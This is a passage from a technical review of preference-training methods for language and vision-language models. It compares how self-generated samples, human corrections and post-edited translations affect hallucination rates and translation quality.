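Two comparisons in this table nearly isolate one property. Qwen's answers and Gemma's rewritten versions had the same average reward, but the rewritten ones were closer to Gemma and gave better results on both tests. Gemma's own answers and its continuations of Qwen's openings were about equally close to Gemma, but the continuations had a higher reward and also did better. So each property seems to matter when the other stays roughly fixed. The best and worst continuations of the same prompt differed in reward by only about 0.015 on average, so a rise of 0.003 is a fifth of that gap.

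Results were best when Qwen's opening was two to ten tokens long. Longer openings made the answers less like Gemma's while adding little to the reward, and beyond about 50 tokens the reward fell. Wang, Li and colleagues chose the length by searching over several values, and they also had Gemma write its continuations with less randomness than its ordinary samples. When they used the same amount of randomness for both, continuations still scored 70.6% on AlpacaEval, so the lower randomness doesn't account for the whole gain. The opening may also change what the answer is about. In one of their examples, Gemma declined to describe a personal event when answering on its own, but told a story when given the opening "A few years ago".

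Li and Khashabi found more support for quality. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on subsets of UltraFeedback, ranking the pairs by different criteria and keeping between the top 10% and the top half. Selecting pairs by total reward worked better than selecting by closeness, by the difference in reward between the two answers, or by how dissimilar the answers were, except when they kept half the data. But the test was unfair to closeness because it measured it by the total log-probability of the two answers, which favours short texts. The consistency weight, which averages over tokens, might have done better.

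*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) likewise concludes that the quality of the chosen answer matters most. If so, human correction should help, since it improves the chosen answer. But correctness was not enough in Yan and colleagues' work, where correct reference solutions were less effective for training than Baichuan's best attempts.

Sun and colleagues found some evidence that closeness matters in its own right. They trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the first round, these pairs added 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own, although Llama was a much better model. After a round of training on UltraFeedback's answers, Zephyr's win rate was 20.8%, close to Llama's 24.6%. Llama's pairs then added 8.6 points, while Zephyr's own added 12.5. Llama's answers were probably still at least as good as Zephyr's, so a plausible reason they helped less is that they were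 less like what Zephyr would write.

The first round is harder to explain by quality and closeness alone. UltraFeedback's answers added 12.7 points, more than twice as much as Llama's, even though Sun and colleagues measured them as lower in quality. They attribute this to variety, since UltraFeedback's answers come from many models and Llama's come from one. But answers from many models also differ more in quality, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of variety. Li and Khashabi found that variety alone did not help. When they made Llama's own samples more varied by raising the randomness or asking for a different answer, both the samples and the trained model became worse.

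All these measurements rely on models as judges. A reward or preference model selected the pairs, and in several cases the same model also measured quality. GPT-4 models then graded the results. A change that made answers score higher with these models would count as both better data and a better policy, even if people disagreed. The comparisons also use equal numbers of prompts or pairs, so they don't show what would happen with equal amounts of human work.

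A human edit could in principle score well on both properties, because it improves the answer and keeps most of the model's wording. But a few unlikely words can noticeably lower the consistency weight. For example, an editor might replace five tokens in a 100-token answer that has a weight of 1. If each new token is about 3,000 times less likely than the one it replaces, as in the earlier example, and the weight of the other tokens stays the same, the answer's weight drops to about 0.67, roughly the level of Gemma's rewrites of Qwen's answers. If the new tokens are only 20 times less likely, the weight stays near 0.86. The effect of replacing five tokens therefore depends on how likely the model was to write the new ones.

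## What happened when image-describing models were trained on corrected descriptions?

Most experiments with corrected pairs use models that take an image and a prompt and produce text. These models often mention things that the image doesn't contain. Even GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading image model in 2023, hallucinated in 45.9% of its answers on one set of prompts, according to Yang and colleagues. Describing images suits research on corrections because an annotator can check each statement against the picture and fix it by changing a few words. Researchers can also count many errors automatically by comparing the objects in a description with a list of the objects in the image.

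Two benchmarks recur in these experiments. AMBER asks for descriptions of 1,004 images. Its *hallucination rate* is the share of descriptions that contain a hallucination, and its *coverage* is the share of the objects listed for each image that the description mentions. Object HalBench, usually run on 300 images, also measures the share of descriptions with at least one invented object. A model can get a low hallucination rate by writing very little, so coverage is a useful check.

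### Human corrections with extra weight on the edits

In *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues had annotators correct the wrong segments in descriptions by the model Muffin, for 1,400 prompts. They then changed DPO so that the corrected words counted for more. Let $y_c$ be the tokens in the changed segments of an answer and $y_u$ the unchanged ones. The modified loss replaces the log-probability of the whole answer with

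$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma |y_c|,$$

where $\gamma$ is greater than 1. If an editor changes 12 tokens out of 64 and $\gamma$ is 5, for example, the changed tokens make up 54% of the total weight instead of 19%.

The division by $N$ also weakens the saturation that the support argument predicts for distant corrections. In the earlier example, the correction started 40 units of log-probability below the original. By the time plain DPO closed that gap, the margin was 4 and the pair's weight had fallen to 0.018. Suppose the answer has 100 tokens, the whole gap lies in the five edited ones, and $\gamma$ is again 5. Closing the gap then changes the weighted average by 5 × 40 / 120, or about 1.7. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin is 0.17 and the pair still has a weight of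 0.46. The division also makes each update smaller, but a higher learning rate can compensate for that.

After training, the share of Muffin's descriptions with an invented object fell from 50.5% to 12.2% on Object HalBench. Yu and colleagues' headline figure is more modest, a 34.8% reduction in the hallucination rate. Some of the gain may not come from the corrections, because they also fine-tuned the model on VQAv2, a dataset of short questions and answers about images, and stopped cropping the training images. Cropping can remove an object that the text still mentions. On a separate set of 146 prompts, human raters still found hallucinations in 55.5% of the trained model's answers.

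This is nevertheless a clear case of fresh edits helping, though it lacks a comparison with pairs of Muffin's own answers.

### Ranking the model's own descriptions

*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) dropped the human editor. The model being trained describes an image several times, changing only the random seed. A language model splits each description into single claims, such as "The clock reads around 11:20", and turns them into yes-or-no questions. A labelling model answers each question from the image. The description with fewer claims marked false becomes the chosen answer. After a round of DPO, the improved model writes new descriptions and the cycle repeats.

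With a 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT as labeller, RLAIF-V cut the Object HalBench rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 54.5% to 10.5%, slightly below the labeller's own 12.6%. That result is close to *RLHF-V*'s 12.2%, but the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of corrections because the two methods started from different models, used different labellers, and trained on different amounts of data (about 16,000 samples for RLAIF-V and 1,400 for *RLHF-V*).

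Another of their experiments is closer to a fair test. Using the RLHF-V dataset, they trained on either the human corrections or the model's own samples, labelled automatically. The hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 28.5% with the corrections and 10.1% with the model's own samples. When they no longer required both answers in an automatically labelled pair to come from the same model under the same conditions, the rate was 25.7%, little better than with the human corrections. So the advantage seems to come mostly from the source of the answers, and less from the labeller.

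Yu, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to style. Two samples from one model are worded similarly, so they differ mainly in accuracy. That explains the failure of mixed-source pairs better than it explains the result for corrections, since a corrected description also keeps most of the original wording. A more likely problem is that the annotators had corrected Muffin's descriptions, while these experiments trained LLaVA. The comparison was therefore between LLaVA's own samples and edits of another model's output. Even so, training on those edits roughly halved LLaVA's original rate of 54.5%.

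Yu, Xu and colleagues, who argued in a 2025 paper that a model's dominant errors survive off-policy training, tested the effect of changing only the chosen answers. They first gave LLaVA-1.5-7B a round of DPO in which the chosen answers came from existing datasets and the rejected ones were the model's own hallucinated answers. Then the model answered each prompt five times, and a classifier with access to the dataset's answer estimated how likely each response was to contain a hallucination. The response rated least likely to contain one became the chosen answer, and the one rated most likely became the rejected answer. For comparison, they kept the same rejected answers but used the dataset's answers as the chosen ones.

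| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench, % | MMHal-Bench, % |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 55.0 | 61 |
| after the first round, with dataset answers | 48.7 | 50 |
| second round, own answers chosen | 13.7 | 34 |
| second round, dataset answers chosen | 24.3 | 48 |
| second round, own answers, unfiltered prompts | 19.0 | 65 |

MMHal-Bench has 96 questions about images, and GPT-4 judges the answers. The table gives the hallucination rate. Training on the model's own answers clearly worked better. But training on the dataset answers also halved the Object HalBench rate in the second round, so off-policy training still removed many errors. The proof behind their argument doesn't cover pairs like these, in which DPO also makes the model's own mistakes less likely.

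The last row shows a risk in using a model's own samples. Normally, Yu, Xu and colleagues discarded every prompt for which all five answers contained hallucinations or none did. Without this filter, the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench rose from 50% after the first round to 65%. The benchmark has only 96 questions, so this increase is about two standard errors and may be partly chance. But it fits Yang and colleagues' complaint that both answers in a self-generated pair may be wrong.

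### Supervised training on the corrections before DPO

Yang and colleagues tried to keep the expert's corrections while making them closer to what the model itself would write. In their method, on-policy alignment (OPA) DPO, the corrections come from GPT-4V rather than people. LLaVA-1.5 first describes an image. GPT-4V then receives the image, the description and an approximate reference answer. It scores each sentence of the description from 1 to 4, names the type of any error and corrects it with as few changes as possible.

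In one example, LLaVA described a man playing a video game in a living room with "a potted plant placed nearby". GPT-4V kept the opening sentence, changed the plant to a vase of flowers on the mantelpiece, and added a sentence about the Christmas decorations, which LLaVA had missed. The corrections are not always right. Yang and colleagues mark parts of GPT-4V's feedback here as hallucinated.

Training has two steps:

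1. The model goes through two epochs of SFT on the corrected descriptions and the reference answers. This raises their probability, and Yang and colleagues call the result the OPA policy.
2. DPO starts from that policy and also uses it as the reference policy, for four more epochs. The original description is the rejected answer, and the corrected description and the reference answer each serve as a chosen one.

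The reference policy changes too, so every pair starts the DPO step at a weight of 0.5 again, even though the model has already moved far towards the corrections.

Yang and colleagues trained two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 on 4,800 prompts and tested each step alone. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Training | AMBER hallucination | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
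| 7B | none | 34.7 | 51.6 | 55.7 |
| 7B | DPO step only | 22.6 | 48.0 | 23.0 |
| 7B | SFT step only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 28.0 |
| 7B | both | 11.6 | 47.9 | 13.0 |
| 13B | none | 31.8 | 51.9 | 51.0 |
| 13B | DPO step only | 27.5 | 50.4 | 32.7 |
| 13B | SFT step only | 21.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 |
| 13B | both | 12.8 | 48.3 | 16.3 |

Even without the first step, DPO on the off-policy corrections reduced the 7B model's hallucinated descriptions by about a third on AMBER and by more than half on Object HalBench. This is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' own claim that a policy can never learn such corrections, unless the model learned to avoid the errors without adopting the new wording.

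Whether DPO helped less than SFT depended on the model and the test. For the 7B model, the two did equally well on AMBER, and DPO did better on Object HalBench. For the 13B model, SFT did clearly better on AMBER, and the two did about equally well on Object HalBench.

SFT followed by DPO did best everywhere, but it would look impressive even if the extra stage of training on good text merely added its own benefit. On AMBER, DPO lowered the 7B model's error rate by 12.1 points without SFT and by 11.6 points after it, so the two benefits simply add up. But DPO removed 50% of the errors that remained after SFT, compared with 35% of the errors when there was no SFT. For the 13B model, the share removed rose from 14% to 40%. On Object HalBench, it rose from 36% to 48% for the 13B model but fell slightly for the 7B model, from 59% to 54%. The case for a real interaction is therefore good for the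 13B model and uncertain for the 7B model. A useful control would give the model the same amount of SFT on good descriptions unrelated to the corrections, and then run DPO.

Another complication is that Yang and colleagues took the reference answers from the chosen side of the RLAIF-V dataset, whose makers had selected them from models' own samples. OPA-DPO therefore builds partly on the approach it competes with. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the RLAIF-V model had an AMBER hallucination rate of 16.2%. That was lower than the 7B model's rate after DPO on corrections alone and higher than its rate after both steps, though the RLAIF-V model was trained on over three times as many samples.

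The SFT policy hardly improved as the number of prompts grew, while the full method kept improving. During DPO, the model seems to have learned something from the contrast between the corrected and original descriptions that it could not learn by copying the corrections.

#### How far each step moved the model

Yang and colleagues also looked for direct evidence of the KL constraint. They plotted the average log-probability per token of 200 heavily revised descriptions under each policy. The distribution barely changed after DPO alone and shifted clearly upwards after both steps. They then averaged the KL divergence between policies over the tokens of these texts.

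| Policies compared | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only, against the starting model | 0.039 | 0.044 |
| SFT only, against the starting model | 0.276 | 0.174 |
| both steps, against the starting model | 0.371 | 0.261 |
| both steps, against the SFT policy | 0.025 | 0.036 |

For the 7B model, the full method moved the policy nearly ten times as far as DPO alone (0.371 against 0.039), and Yang and colleagues conclude that plain DPO can't bridge the gap to the corrections. The last row gives reason to doubt this. If DPO was held back because the corrected text was unlikely, it should have moved the policy further after SFT made that text likely, but it moved it slightly less in both models.

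A simpler explanation for the small shift under DPO is the learning rate, which started at 0.00002 for SFT and 0.000001 for DPO. DPO took roughly eight times as many steps, but at a twentieth of the rate. Determining whether the constraint or the low learning rate limited the shift would require rerunning plain DPO with a higher learning rate or a smaller $\beta$. Even so, a small shift was enough to prevent many hallucinations. DPO alone moved the 7B model by only 0.039 and lowered its AMBER rate from 34.7% to 22.6%.

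#### Extra terms in the loss

The DPO step in these experiments also added two terms to plain DPO. One trains the model to give the chosen answer a higher probability with the intact image than with a copy that has 30% of its pixels masked. The other, an *anchor*, penalises any fall in the chosen answer's probability. Yang and colleagues added it because they had observed likelihood displacement and found that it hurt the results.

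With both the anchor and the image term removed, the method still reached AMBER rates of 16.2% for the 7B model and 16.7% for the 13B model. But about 15% of the descriptions got stuck repeating a phrase or sentence, compared with less than 1% with the complete loss. Removing only the anchor caused repetition in 6.7% of the 7B model's descriptions and 4.6% of the 13B model's, while removing only the image term caused it in 15.7% and 17.1%. Ren links this kind of repetition to the squeezing effect.

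Yang and colleagues also weighted sentences by GPT-4V's scores and said they wanted to concentrate training on the wrong ones. But the table in their appendix gives the largest weight, 2.5, to sentences without errors and the smallest, 1.0, to those that are entirely wrong, which may be a mistake in the table. The weights mattered little, since removing them, along with similar weights in the image term, raised the AMBER rate by only one to two points.

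### Saying less

The models improved partly by leaving out more of what was in the images. After both steps, coverage on AMBER was 3.7 points lower than at the start for the 7B model and 3.6 points lower for the 13B model. In one example, the fully trained model described three people walking through a field but no longer mentioned the trees around it. On a yes-or-no test about objects in images, the share of the 7B model's "yes" answers that were correct (precision) rose from 89.1% to 95.6%. But it said "yes" less often, and its overall accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%.

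This caution comes from the preference step. SFT on the corrections raised coverage in both models, and DPO then lowered it by 4.9 points in the 7B model and 5.8 in the 13B model. DPO without SFT also lowered it. One possible reason is that listing fewer objects is an easy way to move away from the rejected descriptions, though Yang and colleagues don't test this.

Omitting objects can't account for the whole gain. The 7B model covered almost the same share of objects after DPO alone (48.0%) as after both steps (47.9%), but its hallucination rate was 22.6% after DPO alone and 11.6% after both. Yu, Xu and colleagues list a similar hallucination rate for the fully trained 7B model, 11.4%, but a lower coverage of 45.5%, so training may have reduced coverage somewhat more than the original figures suggest. RLAIF-V, which trained on the model's own samples, lost less coverage, with 50.4% in tests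 by Yang and colleagues.

### Old corrections and newer models

Muffin and LLaVA-1.5 date from 2023. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P²-DPO*, repeated part of the comparison on two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, which dates from 2025. They compared plain DPO on RLHF-V's human corrections with their own method, in which the model generates both answers in each pair.

They produce a better answer by showing the model the image together with an enlarged crop of the region it attends to most, and a worse one by partly erasing that region. Another set of pairs contrasts answers to the clean image with answers to a noisy copy. The table gives AMBER hallucination rates in per cent.

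| Model | Before | DPO on human corrections | P²-DPO on own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.4 | 34.5 | 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.1 | 39.5 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.0 | 29.3 | 24.9 |

For the Qwen models, the human corrections made no difference to this rate. The increases of 0.4 and 0.3 points are far too small to count as harm on about a thousand images. Other measures improved a little. For example, invented objects fell from 5.4% to 4.2% of all the objects the 7B model mentioned.

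This result is expected with stale edits, since the annotators had corrected descriptions from much older models. Nobody corrected Qwen's own descriptions, so the experiment doesn't show whether newer models can learn from corrections.

The advantage of P²-DPO isn't clean evidence for training on a model's own samples either. Its chosen answers come from a model with a better view of the image, and its loss has an additional term that rewards using that view. When Zhang and colleagues removed the pairs based on cropping and trained LLaVA with standard DPO on the noise-based pairs alone, the AMBER rate was 34.7%, practically the same as with human corrections. With only the cropping pairs, it was 33.6%. Both kinds of pairs are self-generated, so that alone was not enough to produce the full method's advantage. The full method's rate is also uncertain, since the paper gives it as 26.7% in one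 table and about 29.3% in another.

The choice of loss could matter as much as the choice of data. In the same comparison, LLaVA trained on RLHF-V's human corrections reached 27.3% with V-DPO, a variant of DPO that gives the image more influence during training. That is 7.2 points better than plain DPO on pairs from the same source and about as good as P²-DPO.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to measure how far the human corrections were from what the model would write, using a score called implicit preference strength. This appears to be the chosen answer's log-probability minus the rejected one's under the base model. It averaged −58.5 for the corrected pairs and was negative for 68.3% of them. If this reading is right, the rejected answer's log-probability was 58.5 higher on average, and at $\beta = 0.1$ a typical pair's weight would be below 0.003 by the time the model gave the chosen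 answer the higher probability.

The spread was very wide, however, with a standard deviation of 147, and almost a third of the corrections were already at least as likely as the originals. Differences in length could explain some of this. The contrast with the self-generated pairs, which averaged 12.4 and 45.6, is partly due to selection, because Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs whose log-probability difference fell within a chosen range.

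Their other objection to corrections is that an edit changes the text without teaching the model to use the image. The proof assumes that the edited version depends on the image only through the original description, so editing can't add visual information. That assumption is wrong when a person looks at the picture and writes that the room is empty. Still, DPO could teach the model to mention fewer people in living rooms without making it any better at detecting whether they are there, and an object benchmark would count either change as an improvement.

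## What happened when edited translations were used as preference pairs?

Translators correct machine output as part of their ordinary work, whereas the annotators who corrected image descriptions did so for research. In *post-editing*, a translation system produces a draft and a translator corrects it before publication. *Post-editese* (2019) explains that the practice is common because it is faster than translating from scratch and the results are at least as good. A company that keeps the source text, the draft and the published version gets a corrected pair for every segment, usually a sentence or a short piece of interface text.

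These stores can be large. *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues, 2025) drew 123,518 English–German training examples from the records of the software company SAP. A public collection for Indian languages, *IndicQE-APE* (2026), has 61,032. But SAP had too few edits in other language pairs to train on, and *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper on a translation model from Cohere, calls human post-edits scarce and relies on edits made by a language model.

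Berger and colleagues (2024) and Dhaipule and colleagues (2026) ran the two main experiments that used edited translations as preference pairs. Both used edits of other systems' drafts, so both sides of each pair were off-policy, and the results may not carry over to fresh edits of the model's own drafts.

### German and Russian edits

Berger and colleagues used 7,000 English–German examples from Wikipedia articles and 9,290 English–Russian examples from Microsoft's software. Editors had left 6% of the German drafts and 57% of the Russian drafts unchanged. The model was a version of Tower with no instruction training.

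They compared SFT on the edits with two preference losses. Let $\ell(y)$ be the average log-probability per token of a translation under the policy, and $\bar\Delta(y)$ the change in that average since the start of training. The loss they call dCPO is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dCPO}} = -\,\ell(y_w) + \Big(\bar\Delta(y_w) - \bar\Delta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 .$$

The first term is SFT on the edit, and the second is IPO. The idea of adding an SFT term came from *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024), whose method, CPO, combines SFT with a version of DPO that has no reference policy.

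At their setting of $\beta = 0.1$, the target gap is 5 per token. After IPO training on the German data, the gap on test pairs had grown by only 0.085, less than 2% of the target, so early stopping limited the growth rather than the target. The training signal also barely weakened, because IPO's gradient is proportional to the remaining distance. In their 2025 experiment, Berger and colleagues noticed that a distant target could make the IPO term overwhelm the SFT term, and they replaced the squared loss with one whose gradient stops growing at large distances.

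The five training recipes were SFT, IPO, dCPO, and SFT followed by either preference loss. The table gives scores from XCOMET-XL, a neural network that rates translations, used here without a human reference. It also gives the share of test pairs in which the translation model assigned the edit a higher average log-probability than the draft, excluding pairs where the editor left the draft unchanged.

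| | German score | Russian score | German edit preferred, % | Russian edit preferred, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other system's drafts | 92.78 | 93.07 | | |
| Human edits | 95.55 | 95.29 | | |
| Tower before training | 94.33 | 85.50 | 57.8 | 59.5 |
| SFT | 95.63 | 95.29 | 61.7 | 57.2 |
| IPO | 95.87 | 89.65 | 68.3 | 62.3 |
| dCPO | 95.67 | 95.55 | 67.6 | 62.3 |
| SFT, then IPO | 95.87 | 95.62 | 69.9 | 63.0 |
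| SFT, then dCPO | 95.91 | 95.85 | 69.3 | 68.4 |

In German, preference training alone did at least as well as SFT. Its 0.24 lead on XCOMET-XL is not statistically significant. XCOMET-XL was also used to decide when to stop each run, so a different metric is a useful check. On MetricX, where lower is better, IPO scored 0.95 and SFT 1.18. Both metrics are models, and no human raters compared the translations.

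In Russian, IPO fell far short of SFT. Tower could barely do the task initially and often translated its instructions into Russian while ignoring the source text. IPO rewards only a wider gap between two translations, so it does little to teach a model to translate. It also gains nothing from the 5,263 unedited pairs, which SFT can still use. IPO still raised Tower's score by about four points, so preference training helped less than SFT here but did not cause harm. The dCPO result shows that adding the SFT term was enough to solve the problem.

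SFT followed by preference training gave the best scores in both languages, and the changes in probability suggest why. SFT made the edits more likely, but it also made the uncorrected drafts more likely, although it never trained on them. In Russian, the drafts gained even more than the edits. IPO alone widened the gap between edits and drafts but made both less likely in German. This likelihood displacement was apparently benign, since quality rose. With SFT first, the German edits ended up more likely than at the start, while the drafts stayed near their original level or dropped below it.

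After SFT and IPO, the model still gave the draft a higher probability than the edit in about 30% of German test pairs and 32% of training pairs. Training had corrected the order of a net 28% of the German training pairs that Tower originally ranked wrongly, compared with fewer than 10% in Chen and colleagues' experiments on ordinary preference data. Yet Tower's translations now scored higher than the human edits. As with the AI revisions in D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' work, a model can improve a good deal without coming to favour the corrected texts. The German data are a mild test of the support argument, though, because Tower favoured most of the edits from the start.

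### Errors the new model shares with the old one

Berger and colleagues' terminology experiment shows that an old system's mistakes can still be relevant to a new model. Its examples came from several translation systems that SAP had used over a number of years. In each example, a translator had replaced one valid dictionary term with another. The dictionary lists 27 German translations of "transfer", for example, and the right one depends on whether the text is about goods, data or a phone call.

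After SFT on the edits, Tower chose the right term 53.7% of the time. It made exactly the same mistake as the old system 34.4% of the time, although the SFT data did not include that system's drafts. Ambiguous words presumably cause similar errors in different systems. The old drafts were therefore still a good source of errors to train against.

Preference training on these pairs helped only a little. The best combination applied both SFT and a preference loss to whole sentences and to the terms alone, and reached 56.3%, compared with 55.8% for SFT on sentences and terms without a preference loss. Combining SFT with the preference loss on whole sentences gave 54.6% and significantly lowered COMET, a general quality score. Training on the terms alone also lowered COMET, so the model needed continued SFT on full sentences to preserve the rest of its translations.

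### Edits that a newer model has surpassed

Dhaipule and colleagues studied a model that was already strong. Their definition of stale data, put formally, uses a set $K$ of quality dimensions, the quality $Q_k(x,y)$ of translation $y$ on dimension $k$, and a translation $y_b$ sampled from the current model. In a non-negligible share of examples, there is a small subset $S$ of $K$ such that

$$Q_k(x,y_w) > Q_k(x,y_b)\ \text{ for } k \in S, \qquad Q_k(x,y_w) < Q_k(x,y_b)\ \text{ for } k \notin S .$$

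The model was GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. Dhaipule and colleagues used *translation edit rate* (TER) to measure how closely the edits followed the old system. TER is roughly the number of word changes needed to turn one text into another, divided by the text's length. For English–Hindi, the average TER was 0.426 between the edits and the old system's drafts, and 0.517 between the edits and the new model's translations. The edits were closer to the old drafts, though the editors had still changed a lot.

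These distances don't measure quality, and the paper gives no scores for the edits themselves. The SFT results are indirect evidence of the edits' quality, because SFT pulls the model towards the edits. SFT raised the share of translations that passed the fluency check by 12.1 percentage points and the share that passed the accuracy check by 1.5, but lowered the share with correct terminology by 3.3. This suggests that the edits were better than the model's translations in some ways and worse in others, as the definition requires.

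#### The StalePO loss

Dhaipule and colleagues wanted the model to learn from the difference between draft and edit without copying either. Their loss, StalePO, has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\sigma(\tilde r_w) - \sigma(\tilde r_w - \tilde r_l)}_{\text{downward preference}} + \lambda \underbrace{\max\Big(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b \mid x)}\Big)}_{\text{anchor}}, \qquad \tilde r(y) = \beta\big[\Delta(y) + \alpha\, D(y)\big].$$

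The preference part of the loss has the form of APO-down, which tends to make both answers less likely, and the rejected one more so. At the first step, it pushes only on the rejected draft, because the two forces on the edit cancel. The edit starts to lose probability only after the draft does. For example, when the draft's reward has fallen to −1 and the edit's is still 0, the loss pushes the draft down with a strength of 0.197 and the edit with 0.053.

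The anchor applies to the model's own translation $y_b$, sampled before training. It pushes the probability of $y_b$ back up, but only when that probability falls below its starting value. Including $y_b$ adds on-policy text to a data set that otherwise has none.

The remaining part, $D(y)$, compares the whole distribution over next words with the reference policy's at every position in the text and adds up the KL divergences:

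$$D(y) = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

To lower the draft's reward, the loss pushes the model to make the draft's words less likely while keeping $D$ small. Each divergence weights words by their probability under the reference policy, so suppressing a word that the new model rarely uses adds little to $D$, while taking probability from its usual words adds a lot. Dhaipule and colleagues intend this to stop the model from concentrating its probability on a few words, a problem closely related to Ren's squeezing effect.

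#### Results and ablations

For Hindi, a classifier selected about 24,000 edits that modernised the style or fixed punctuation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged 5,000 test translations on seven checks: legality, markup, terminology, local formats, company style, accuracy and fluency. The table gives percentage-point changes from the untrained model. The last column is the change in the share of segments that passed all seven checks. Amazon doesn't disclose the absolute rates.

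| Training | Style | Fluency | Accuracy | All checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the edits | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 | +1.8 |
| DPO | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| DPO with the anchor | +1.2 | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| DPO with the token-level term | +1.4 | +1.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Downward preference alone | +2.3 | +0.2 | −1.2 | +0.6 |
| Downward preference with the anchor | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 | +7.4 |
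| StalePO (all three) | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 | +14.9 |
| StalePO, judged by translators | +15.9 | +37.3 | −3.5 | +13.8 |

Professional translators checked 2,000 of the Hindi segments and found nearly the same overall gain as the automatic judge, but they attributed more of it to fluency, where they recorded more than twice the improvement the judge did. For Turkish, with 10,000 unfiltered edits, StalePO gained 4.6 points and DPO lost 0.2. Translators did not check the Turkish results.

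Dhaipule and colleagues conclude that all three parts are necessary. Their results support this for the downward preference and the anchor, which each achieved little alone but produced a large gain together. The token-level term doubled the gain, but the model improved by 7.4 points without it. No run combined the anchor and the token-level term without the downward preference. The standard deviations come from repeatedly sampling translations from a single trained model, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

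The anchor's large effect is surprising because it only keeps the model's own translations from becoming less likely. Without it, training with the downward loss moved the model steadily away from those translations. The anchor limits how much of the probability taken from the old draft can go to bad outputs. It may also act as a small amount of SFT on the model's own text when that text starts to become less likely. If so, part of StalePO's success comes from adding on-policy data to the stale pairs.

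The main drawback was a loss of accuracy in Hindi. The company's style guide specifies everyday Hindi, often English words in Hindi spelling, instead of formal vocabulary derived from Sanskrit. The trained model sometimes simplified too far. The translators traced most of the loss to minor cases of untranslated text, while mistranslations and omissions hardly changed. Leaving an English word untranslated looks like an exaggeration of the style that training encouraged. In Turkish, where the data had not been filtered for style, accuracy rose by one point.

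### When the edits also serve as references

Many translation metrics compare a model's output with a human reference. BLEU measures shared word sequences, and COMET is a neural metric that also uses the reference. If the references are edits of an old system's drafts, a translation scores better when it resembles those drafts. On the Hindi test set, this bias put the methods almost entirely in the wrong order.

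| Training | All checks | TER (lower is better) | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51.6 | 83.6 | 37.4 |
| SFT on the edits | +1.8 | 50.2 | 83.7 | 45.8 |
| DPO | −0.4 | 50.4 | 83.8 | 39.1 |
| Downward preference with the anchor | +7.4 | 56.8 | 83.1 | 41.0 |
| StalePO | +14.9 | 53.5 | 82.9 | 36.4 |

A developer who relied on BLEU would have chosen SFT over StalePO. One cause of this ranking is the change of style. Where the guide calls for the English word "enter" in Hindi spelling, an edit may use the formal Hindi verb, so every metric that counts matching words gives a lower score to the version the company wants. Some of StalePO's real accuracy errors may also have lowered its scores, but the translators' verdict shows that the overall ranking is misleading.

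Freitag, Caswell and Roy (2019) had seen such a conflict in *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases*, where they trained a model to make machine translations read more naturally. Human ratings improved, but BLEU fell on test sets whose references were translations of the source text. Edited references add another bias. *Post-editese* found that post-edited translations are simpler and follow the source language more closely than translations from scratch. In an extreme case, *IndicQE-APE* tested three automatic correction systems on four language pairs. In three pairs, no system scored better than leaving the draft alone, because the human editors had often changed nothing.

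The same problem affects evidence in favour of corrections. Vieira, Castaldo and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Domain Adaptation for LLM-based MT using Contrastive Preference Optimization*, simulated fresh edits of software texts. The rejected answer was Llama-3-8B-Instruct's current translation, and the chosen one came from a *translation memory*, a store of approved human translations. With 14,700 segments, CPO raised the COMET score from 77.3 to 95.8 for Portuguese and from 36.5 to 85.8 for Korean. SFT reached 89.2 and 76.7, respectively. The test references came from the same kind of store as the chosen answers, so some of the gain may be a closer match to its wording, though matching that wording is part of quality for a company that requires it. CPO's advantage over SFT is harder to explain this way, since both trained on the same human translations.

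### Unlike the model's text, or worse than it

SFT helps show whether old edits failed because the new model would rarely write them or because it can write something better. SFT directly raises the probability of the human text, so if it works and preference training doesn't, the text was worth learning but preference training didn't teach it. If SFT also helps little, the text may be worse than what the model can already write.

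By this test, the Russian edits were good. SFT on them raised Tower's score by almost ten points, while IPO raised it by only four. The Hindi edits were mixed at best, since SFT on them improved the pass rate by less than two points and made terminology worse. But Dhaipule and colleagues didn't measure how probable the edits were under GPT-OSS. The Hindi texts may have been both inferior and unlikely, so DPO's failure on Hindi can't be attributed to one cause.

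Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, came closer to separating the causes, though they used human translations written from scratch. They trained ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model, on pairs in which the chosen translation was always the human one. The rejected translation came from ALMA or GPT-4 and was worse than the human one, at least according to a version of XCOMET. They discarded any prompt for which neither system's translation scored lower.

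| Chosen translation | Before | After SFT | After CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| human | 87.80 | 88.04 | 81.95 |
| GPT-4's | 87.80 | 89.81 | 89.69 |

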